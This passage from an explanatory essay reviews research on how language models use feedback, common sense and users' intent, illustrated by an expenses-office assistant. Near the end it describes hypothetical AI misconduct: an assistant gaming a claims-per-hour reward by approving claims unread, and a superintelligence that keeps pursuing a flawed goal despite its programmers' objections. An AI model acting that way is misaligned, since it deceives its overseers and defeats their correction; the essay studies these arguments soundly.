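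The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, two of factual questions, two of exam questions from many subjects, one of difficult science questions, and two kinds of multiplication. Jiang and colleagues also estimated a target score for each task, which a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback, allowing for the tutor's mistakes.

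The solvers improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on the science questions.

Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with the tutor's explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But models sometimes ignored even simple feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they could have found the answer by trying each option in turn, but they often repeated the same one or two wrong options. When the researchers had two of the Llama models generate 25 answers and discarded those already tried, scores improved but stayed below the target.

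Another model sorted the two Claude solvers' remaining errors on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. The label does not explain why the solver failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these judgements.

#### Multiplication with altered rules

The two multiplication tasks seem to offer an explanation. In the first, the solvers multiplied ordinary five-digit numbers, such as 78934 × 62851, and both Claude models became nearly perfect with feedback. In the second, they had to treat the digits as base-16 numbers, where "10" stands for sixteen, so 8 × 2 is written as 10. No model passed 20%, even after ten rounds.

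The models' knowledge of ordinary arithmetic may have blocked the new rules, but the results don't establish this. A strong prior would have that effect, as it did in the calculation about Fridays. But the tutor also made mistakes in base 16, so the target for this task was lower too. The solvers fell short even of the lower target, but they also did so on tasks with no altered rules. The unfamiliar calculation may have been harder. A better test would use a tutor that never miscalculated, and would compare this calculation with an equally long one whose rules were new but didn't conflict with ordinary arithmetic.

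Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes and mostly ruled them out. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers did not improve less. Solvers were not much more resistant to feedback on questions that needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. They also found no consistent link with familiarity, but they tested this on only one Llama model and measured familiarity by Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions. That test gives little evidence about whether all the ordinary arithmetic in the training text makes base 16 harder to learn.

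### Later tests of the same ability

The solvers in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on seven benchmarks. It compared five independent attempts with up to five attempts in which the model received feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that required reasoning in specialised fields, no model solved more than about 14% with independent attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback.

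That gain is large, but it comes from few tasks. Some of it probably came from teaching the model something new, because the feedback could draw on marking criteria that the model hadn't seen. Models also differed greatly in how well they used feedback. On one set of programming tasks, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.8 percentage points with independent attempts to 51.7 with feedback. On a test of following complex instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 to 6.7. Some models resubmitted the same answer unchanged. Others fixed everything in the feedback but broke a requirement they had previously met.

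A model that improves over several attempts may be benefiting from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, using 13 open-weight models as both students and teachers. The table gives the average share of problems that students solved within ten attempts.

| Task | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the student itself | Feedback from the best teacher |
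|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguistic puzzles with new rules | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Feedback that a model wrote for itself usually added little to plain retries, while feedback from the best teacher added 9 to 17 percentage points. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit, since the researchers chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. A student's result depended more on the student than on the teacher. GPT-OSS-120B began ahead of Gemma 4 31B in mathematics, programming and linguistic puzzles, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead.

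Of these tasks, the linguistic puzzles are most like the altered multiplication, because they require a model to work out unfamiliar rules. They also had the lowest final score. But students did badly on them without feedback too, so the low score could again reflect a conflict with prior knowledge or ordinary difficulty.

The content of the feedback matters as well as its source. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of translating English requirements into a formal language for describing timing, compared specific corrections with a general instruction to try again. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with specific corrections across four models.

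A record of a failed attempt can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that used software tools. Once a failed command and its error message were in the conversation, all six became more likely to write the same command again. On 19% of the items, their most probable output was an exact copy of the failed command, compared with none beforehand. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command, whatever the error message said. For models like these, it might help to delete the failed attempt and keep only the lesson from it.

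### What users can tell a model

In most of these tests, the feedback came from a program or another model, and the right answer was known. Users, by contrast, often know what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined feedback that people gave spontaneously in real conversations, such as when they rephrased a request or pointed out an error. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve the original response, once with the user's feedback and once without.

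| Problems resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Large model, deliberately damaged answers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, deliberately damaged answers | 42.7% | 77.9% |

For the last two rows, the researchers introduced errors into good answers. One original answer gave a command for deleting inactive accounts from a database, and the damaged version deleted every account. A model could probably recognize this error once someone pointed it out, so the feedback would count as elicitation. Telling the small model only that something was wrong added about 10 percentage points, while explaining how to fix it added about 32.

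The results for real conversations are less reliable. Another model judged whether each revision resolved the user's complaint, and its agreement with a human check was only 0.24 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers. The comparison also favours feedback by design, because a model that isn't given the complaint has little chance of resolving one that no reader could have guessed. The results are still useful evidence about human intent, because they show how much of what users want is missing from their first request.

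The researchers left out feedback that applied only to one user, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. About half of the real feedback was irrelevant to other users. The filter makes sense for a developer who wants one model to serve everyone. But personal feedback is the clearest case of users teaching a model something new, since it can't learn from pretraining what a particular user eats, so the study may understate how much users can add.

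The small model also resolved fewer problems with users' feedback (53%) than the large model did without any (70%). Users can tell a model what to do, but their comments can't easily supply all the skill it needs to do it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues noticed that language models often failed to recognise the improvement. They selected damaged answers that the large model had repaired only when given feedback, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the repaired version with the unrepaired one. It chose the repaired version only 54.6% of the time, and seemed to favour changes of style over corrections of content. The researchers speculate that users' feedback contains information that the models lack. Errors that are hard to fix may also be hard to notice, even for a model that has the relevant knowledge. Either way, a developer who used such a judge to reward revisions could train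 a model to ignore good feedback.

### Can reinforcement learning create new abilities?

In these experiments, models revised their answers within a conversation while their parameters stayed the same, whereas reinforcement learning changes the parameters. In mathematics and programming, developers often reward a model when a program confirms that its final answer is right, which is a form of outcome supervision. Researchers disagree about whether this gives models new abilities or makes them use old ones more reliably.

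Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 200 attempts per problem, the pretrained model has a 98% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

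Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2025. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), they found that pretrained models caught up with the trained versions when both had many attempts. The usual interpretation is that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and made its attempts less varied. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also cites evidence that pretrained models already backtrack and check their work, two habits that people often credit to reinforcement learning.

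Pass@k checks only the final answer, and in hundreds of attempts a model may reach the right number by luck or through bad reasoning. The measure can therefore overstate what the pretrained model could do, just as 40 correct decisions overstated what the expenses assistant had learned. The model's ability is also of little use to a person who has to find the one good answer among 200. An improvement from 2% to 90% makes an unusable assistant useful, even if it counts as mere selection.

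*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can improve small steps that a model sometimes gets right, and that the model can then combine these steps into solutions it did not previously produce. This could work because improvements to each step compound. If a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95%, it solves the problem about 36% of the time. Someone sampling the original model would be unlikely to find the full solution, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

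Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Someone who looks at whole solutions will say that training created the ability, while someone who looks only at the individual steps will say the model had it all along, as Dietterich said of programs that only make deductions.

The evidence also varies with how the model is trained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model mostly repeats choices that have already earned rewards and rarely tries a potentially better one, so its range can shrink. The paper also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning occasionally produced correct solutions beyond the original model's reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which training on a stronger model's outputs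 raised pass@k where reinforcement learning did not. This result would be expected if the stronger model supplied something the weaker one lacked.

The survey also says that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities because it never introduces choices outside the pretrained model's distribution. This is too strong if it means that some solutions are impossible. Their probability is usually tiny rather than zero, so the obstacle is how long it would take to produce one by chance.

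### The need for a first success

Self-training methods face the same obstacle. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes a chain of thought for each question in a set and is then fine-tuned on the chains that end in the right answer. The process then repeats. If the model never answers a certain kind of question correctly, it gets no training examples for that kind. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* notes the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, where a model that never produces a correct solution receives no reward.

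The number of attempts needed rises quickly as success becomes rarer. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and each has a 10% chance of success, it will succeed at least once on 57% of problems. If the chance is 0.1%, it will succeed on fewer than 1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems a model can't yet solve are the ones that most require new reasoning, and that the model learns nothing from them in standard training. Its remedy is a curriculum, an ordered course of training.

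Another remedy, used in STaR, is to give the model the correct answer as a hint when it fails and have it write reasoning that leads to that answer. This produces training text for questions the model couldn't solve, but it encourages the model to start from a conclusion and justify it, as the written reasons for preferences did in the work by Just and colleagues.

Training a model on every chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer is risky even without hints. If the expenses assistant had to approve or reject each claim, and half the claims deserved approval, it would be right half the time by guessing. Many of the chains it then learned from would contain bad reasons. The method works best where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

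A comment doesn't require a first success. The officer can explain the Friday rule to an assistant that has never once applied it.

### Which limits could better training remove?

As with the 40 past claims, feedback can't, even in principle, teach a rule that nobody mentions and that has never affected a decision, unless the model's prior happens to favour it. Feedback that a model writes for itself may help it use what it knows, but can't supply a fact about the office that the model has no way to obtain.

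Other limits can be overcome with more data or compute. Donoway and colleagues consider a task with many separate concepts, where the model must see an example of each. If the office has 50 equally common rules and each claim illustrates one of them, it takes about 225 claims on average for every rule to come up at least once. A rule that applies to one claim in 10,000 would take far longer to appear. The office could avoid much of this wait by writing the rules down and teaching them to the model before it sees any claims, for example by training it on documents. More compute can also overcome the wait for a rare first success, though the amount needed can be impractically large.

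A model needs a first success when its training format lets it learn only from its own successful attempts. A demonstration or an explanation can remove that need. The format also determines whether a lesson lasts beyond the conversation. When Song and colleagues rewarded only revised answers, the lessons barely did.

Training a model on the comments themselves might make the lesson last, but the model may also learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns of this risk in methods that train a model to turn a critique into a correction. An expenses assistant trained this way could accept a claimant's assurance that directors don't need receipts as readily as it accepts the Friday rule from a finance officer.

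It is not yet clear whether feedback friction is a limit in principle or whether training could reduce it. Jiang and colleagues didn't try training their solvers to make better use of feedback, though they suggest it as the most promising next step. Newer tests give some reason for optimism. Yen and colleagues and Cupiał and colleagues each gave models the same kind of feedback on the same tasks, and found that some recovered from far more of their failures than others. If friction were a limit in principle, all the models would probably have gotten stuck.

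## When the model's common sense is wrong or not shared

An assistant's everyday knowledge can fail a finance officer in three ways. The assistant may lack a fact that any colleague would know. It may follow common practice instead of instructions, for example by accepting Friday claims because offices normally do, when the officer has told it not to. Or it may assume something that most people would but this officer doesn't, such as that the company pays for wine at a client dinner. More everyday knowledge would supply a missing fact, but it could also make the assistant more likely to override the Friday rule, and it wouldn't reveal what this officer thinks about wine.

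### What people don't write down

People rarely state the obvious, so text is a distorted record of ordinary life. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". A program that judged frequency by counting phrases would rank murder as more common than breathing. Similarly, people in an office write at length in emails about disputed claims and hardly mention the thousands that went through without trouble.

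*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events are nearly absent from text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. Models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because writers take likely events for granted and focus on the unlikely ones.

Colour is a simple test of reporting bias, since people have little reason to write that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' beliefs about colour matched the biased text more closely than they matched human perception, especially for objects that come in only one colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, with similar questions and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone. *Scale Can't Overcome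 Pragmatics* argues that size does not solve the problem for models that combine text with images, because people also leave the obvious out of captions.

The direct remedy is to write down the missing facts. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, large collections of commonsense statements supplied what ordinary text had left out. But someone has to notice that a fact is missing before they can add it, and people are bad at noticing facts they never need to state.

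### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* tested 53 models on the question that month, and only five answered correctly every time.

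Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer is also ambiguous. When asked whether to walk or drive to get a car washed, a model may say "drive" because the car has to be there or because it usually recommends driving. To tell which, they asked about similar situations without the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

One experiment measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that reasons from the need for the car should favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Six models still preferred to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B,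 answered "drive", but it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its correct answer therefore depended on a weak general preference for walking as well as on the need for the car.

The researchers then built 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words, and had human raters confirm that the edit reverses the better choice. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. They tested ten models, using the versions available in July 2026. The table shows how often some of these models chose the action that met the hidden requirement. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

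| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the researchers kept only the questions on which raters agreed. The best models still come close to them. All ten models made more mistakes by applying a requirement that no longer held than by missing one that still held. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it behaved as if one applied in 18% of the cases where none applied.

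The original weakness remains, though. When an object had to be present at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was correct only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly answered "drive" 46% of the time.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 1,145 questions with impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each question also includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go ahead 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These results don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote and selected questions until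 a strong model failed them.

The models often had the relevant knowledge. GLM-5.1 detected the problem but continued anyway in 44.0% of cases, and detected it and stopped in only 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had accepted the impossible premise could often supply it. A model that answers a car wash question wrongly may therefore have learned that the car has to be at the car wash but failed to use that fact, so the error needn't come from a gap in knowledge left by reporting bias.

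### Do prompts and reminders help?

If a model has the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo (2026) tried this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered the car wash question wrongly in all 20 attempts without help. Telling it about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Making it set out the situation and the task before answering helped more, raising the rate to 85%.

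*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found this remedy fragile. The same kind of instruction produced correct answers in all 100 attempts when used alone, but in only 0% to 30% of attempts when it was part of a longer prompt of the sort companies use in products.

A prompt that helps a model on one question may also make it worse on others. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models and measured whether the models got better at telling when a requirement applied. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions made it more likely to apply requirements that had been removed. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, raised DeepSeek R1's rate of this mistake by 31 percentage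 points. Wu and colleagues say that simple prompts substantially reduced the failures they found, but every question in their test contains a trap. A high score therefore can't show whether a prompt has also made a model reject tasks that are possible.

Stating the requirement outright worked better for the models that needed it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" improved Llama 4 Scout's choices by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover did. Stronger models gained at most 7 points because they seldom missed the requirement. But the user has to know what the model will overlook, and a user who knows that the car must be at the car wash has little reason to ask.

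Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that telling a grading model the hidden requirement behind a question can make its grades less accurate. When they told GPT-5.4 the requirement for each pair, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied. Without that information, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly. A judge that learns the officer's rationale, "no receipt", might likewise penalise an assistant for approving a mileage claim, for which no receipt could exist. Human rationales therefore need to include the conditions under which they hold.

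### When the usual meaning wins

Sometimes the user states an exception and the model follows the usual rule anyway. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, collected early examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks, several of which gave an instruction that conflicted with something the model had learned in pretraining.

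One task redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Another asked for a quotation ending in "heavy" and gave its opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". People found the intended answers obvious. But the largest model in every family tested on redefinitions did worse than the smallest, and in most families, performance on the quotation task fell steadily with size. The researchers think the larger models had learned the usual pattern more firmly and so gave less weight to the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found something similar in programming. When a short program swapped the names of two standard Python functions, models preferred the usual code, which was now wrong.

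These results come from models that are now several years old, and the trend was never universal. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in large enough models on six of the contest's 11 tasks. One worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all of them. Adding an example is easy for a single known exception, but someone has to write one for each task.

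Reasoning models from 2025 mostly did even better. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning helped all the models tested to repeat ungrammatical sentences without correcting them. Longer reasoning also helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to complete familiar quotations in unfamiliar ways, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on that task with extended reasoning.

#### Redefining π as Planck's constant

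In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on harder redefinitions. They changed the values of 15 constants and asked questions of increasing difficulty. In the hardest version, they swapped one constant for another of a very different size, such as π for Planck's constant, and asked a multi-step question. The table shows how many of the 15 questions each of three Llama 3 models answered correctly with the normal values, and how many it answered with the old value after the swap. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

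| Model | Correct with normal values | Old answer after swap, own words | Old answer after swap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |

Larger models seem more stubborn, but this is partly because a model can give the old answer only if it can work it out, and the smallest model often couldn't. When the models answered in their own words, the number of old answers as a percentage of the number they had originally got right was similar for the 8B model (38%) and the 70B model (42%), but much higher for the 405B model (73%).

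The questions are also ambiguous about what the user wants. One asks for the Earth's surface area after the user redefines π as Planck's constant. A sensible person might give the usual area, because redefining π doesn't change the Earth's size. On the simplest questions, where the user assigned a new value such as −10 and asked for its first digit, the 405B model never used the old value. The results are therefore strong evidence that models follow a redefinition less consistently as its consequences become more remote, but weaker evidence that they ignore what users mean.

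Worked examples again helped many of the models most, while asking for a chain of thought generally did not help. Changing the prompt shifted the rate of old answers by about 16 percentage points on average, so no prompt removed the problem.

#### An instruction that later text undoes

Even a redefinition that works at first can lose its effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to read one word as another, for 870 pairs of words. If "letter" now means "mouse", for example, the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray..." should end in "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the newly correct word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

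The researchers then added one ordinary sentence, about a mouse eating crumbs, between the instruction and the test. This made "mouse" the preferred ending again. Without the instruction, the same sentence had almost no effect. The experiment tested only Qwen2.5-14B, a model of modest size, so it doesn't establish how the frontier models of 2026 behave.

The model's response may be reasonable, since a human listener might also conclude that a definition no longer holds if the speaker who gave it then uses the word differently. But the second use may come from someone else. Suppose the officer tells the assistant that "approved" means approved by the auditor, and then pastes in an email in which a manager writes that a trip was "approved". The assistant could return to the ordinary meaning even though the officer hasn't changed the definition.

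Local documents can therefore weaken an exception as well as explain it. If an office supplies a glossary along with hundreds of emails that use the same words in their usual sense, the emails may influence the assistant more. Rewriting the emails to match the glossary would take a lot of work. It may be simpler to write "auditor-approved" than to redefine "approved". If the rule itself is unusual, like the altered multiplication rules that every model failed at even after feedback, the office would need to test the assistant on cases where the usual rule and its own rule give different answers.

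### Common sense that people don't share

People often disagree about the right answer, unlike in the cases so far, where they agreed and the model missed it. Whiting and Watts (2024) measured how widely people share common sense, using 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 claims. Each person saw 50 claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would (CSSLab, *commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*).

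People agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world. Whiting and Watts then looked for groups of people who all shared the same set of beliefs, using a model to predict the answers participants had not given. Most of these groups either had few people or agreed on few claims, and Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". Race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference, so an assistant could not work out a person's common sense from a demographic profile.

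Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same claims to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority, and combined the two:

commonsensicality = √(agreement with the majority × correct prediction of the majority)

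A model's own opinion of a claim can differ from its prediction of what most people think. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. Of 21 people who rated the saying, 12 agreed.

By this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, and some small, old models did as well as much larger ones. Many of the models are now out of date. Because a person who disagrees with the majority about a proverb has not made a mistake, the score is better read as a measure of how typical a model's judgements are than of how much it knows.

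Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" to a claim as the share of an imaginary population that would agree with it. They then compared how much consensus each claim attracted among these populations and among people. The highest correlation was 0.43, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The true gap is probably wider than this. Each claim had only about 23 human ratings, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement between the halves, whereas the researchers compared the models with the full sample, whose averages are less noisy.

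#### Differences between cultures

The people in these studies were English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The journal version of *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* notes that a model's rank could change with the comparison group. GPT-4o ranked below two-thirds of this sample, but nobody knows how it would rank among American college students alone. The small effect of race and politics within the sample is also weak evidence about differences between countries.

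Cultures may differ in what they leave unsaid. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which people from different cultures followed the same instructions but described different features of the same image. If so, a model trained mostly on one culture's text would learn to leave out what that culture leaves out, as well as learning its opinions. Machidon and colleagues compared annotators' moral grounds with models', and the annotators often disagreed with one another even though they came from similar backgrounds.

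#### Why an average is the wrong target

A model that matched the human majority perfectly could still misread most individuals. Suppose that handling expenses involves ten unstated assumptions, that 80% of officers hold each of them, and that holding one makes an officer no more likely to hold another. If the assistant adopts the majority view every time, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of officers agree with it on all ten. In reality some assumptions go together, which would raise the figure, but the small groups that Whiting and Watts found suggest full agreement is rare.

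Averaging preferences can also produce a rule that nobody wants. If half the officers reimburse tips of up to 20% and half reimburse none, the average is a limit of 10%, which suits neither group. More data about officers in general would only make the estimate of the split more precise. The assistant needs information about the particular officer it is working for to learn which group that officer belongs to.

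The simplest way to get it is to ask. A question is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

where p is the probability that the assistant's guess is right. Say a wrong decision about wine takes 20 minutes to put right and a question takes one minute of the officer's time. If 60% of officers would pay for the wine, guessing costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If 99% would pay, guessing costs 12 seconds and the question is a nuisance.

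Indirect evidence suggests that such information is worth having. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models resolved more of users' problems when they had the users' comments. Those comments came after a bad answer, and the study did not test whether asking a question beforehand would have worked as well. Training can also make a model ask for clarification too often. Google DeepMind's training examples led one model to do so even about 1 + 1.

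The calculation also depends on an accurate value of p. Nguyen and colleagues found that many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for claims that people disagreed about, probably because post-training rewards a single preferred answer. An assistant that is 99% sure about the wine when officers are split 60 to 40 will never ask. It also won't ask about a requirement it hasn't noticed, such as the need to bring the car.

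Once the officer has answered, the office can write the answer down so that the assistant doesn't have to ask again: "We pay for wine at client dinners, up to one bottle for every four people." But another officer may disagree with the note, and someone has to update it when the policy changes.

### Situations that nobody has common sense about

Some situations are too new for people to have shared expectations. For example, the office might replace its one assistant with several hundred AI agents, some to book travel, some to file claims and some to approve them. No finance officer has worked in such an office, so there is no ordinary practice for the agents to learn from text.

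An office that replaces its clerks with AI agents may reuse its old rules, such as having a second clerk check every claim over £1,000 because two people rarely make the same mistake. If each clerk misses 10% of forged receipts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But two copies of one model looking at the same image may miss almost exactly the same forgeries. The reason for the rule would then no longer hold, and the second check would add very little even though the agents were following the rule.

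Another rule lets claims under £15 through without a check, because nobody would bother to file hundreds of them. That was a reasonable assumption about busy employees, but an agent can file hundreds of claims in a minute. It might do so innocently, by submitting each bus fare separately. Both rationales depend on facts that seemed too obvious to mention: people work slowly, there are few of them, and they make different mistakes.

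Every past clerk was human, so a model that has learned such a rationale from familiar cases can't tell from those cases alone that the rationale depends on human limits. The receipt rule and the £500 rule were impossible to separate for the same reason. When neither instructions nor experience settles the question, the model may also fall back on other expectations from pretraining, including ones from fiction about AI.

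Asking is less useful here than it was with the wine, because the officer may have no view until the question comes up, and several hundred agents could raise more questions than anyone can answer. The office can do better by stating each rule's purpose and assumptions. If it wrote "two checkers whose mistakes are unlikely to coincide," the agents would know that a second copy of the same model doesn't count. The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues modestly supports this approach, because documents about the charter helped, though not reliably, with clauses that the training examples had never demonstrated. The office would still need to plant forged receipts and count how many get past both checkers.

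## Knowing what people want and acting on it

Suppose the office's assistant has all the common sense it needs. It knows that a menu doesn't prove an expense, follows the Friday rule and remembers what each officer thinks about wine. The office then starts rewarding it for how many claims it closes per hour. The assistant could approve every claim without reading it and still correctly tell anyone who asked that the finance staff want proof of each expense.

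A model has knowledge of intent if it can say or predict what a person wants. Its disposition is what it tends to do with that knowledge. The same knowledge can serve very different ends. A forger, for example, needs to know exactly what finance officers look for. Common sense supplies the knowledge, but researchers have argued for years about how hard it is to give a model the right disposition.

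### A wish with too many conditions

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a machine that can bring about any outcome they specify. The machine doesn't accept instructions in English, so they enter a measurable goal: the further the mother is from the centre of the building, the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If they forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

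The person could keep adding conditions. They want their mother unburned and preferably not traumatised, and they would have to decide whether saving her is worth the life of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He says a full description of one person's judgements would be finite but not small.

In 2024 he added a note correcting a misreading. His point was that anyone building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have to put something very complicated into its goals, not that it would fail to understand human values.

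Rob Bensinger, who like Yudkowsky belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this distinction in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes its main passage, which amounts to this:

1. A superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant.
2. Its actions would still depend on the goal they gave it earlier, when they understood human values imperfectly.
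3. Understanding that they wanted something else would not make it change that goal.
4. So it would go on pursuing a flawed goal, knowing that they consider it flawed.

The programmers couldn't solve this by telling the system to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them, because they would have to code that instruction too, with the same imperfect understanding. An online post, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, describes Yudkowsky's view of an AI programmed to make humans happy. The AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip and listens to their protests. It understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but carries on because nobody programmed it to do what they want.

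The second step fits language models poorly. Their developers don't write a goal in code, and pretraining gives a model a good grasp of ordinary language before anyone trains it as an assistant. Bensinger has accepted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such language ability so early. But the third step doesn't depend on when a model gains that understanding.

### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) considers whether ordinary training might produce an AI that acts on human values without any special method. The argument covers both what a system knows and what it does with that knowledge.

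A system that predicts the world well must contain information about human values, because people's values affect what they do. But the information might be hard to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it is labelled "tree". Real neural networks often represent trees simply, such as by the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever matters at a distance and drops details such as the exact pattern of the bark. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained for prediction would also represent human values simply.

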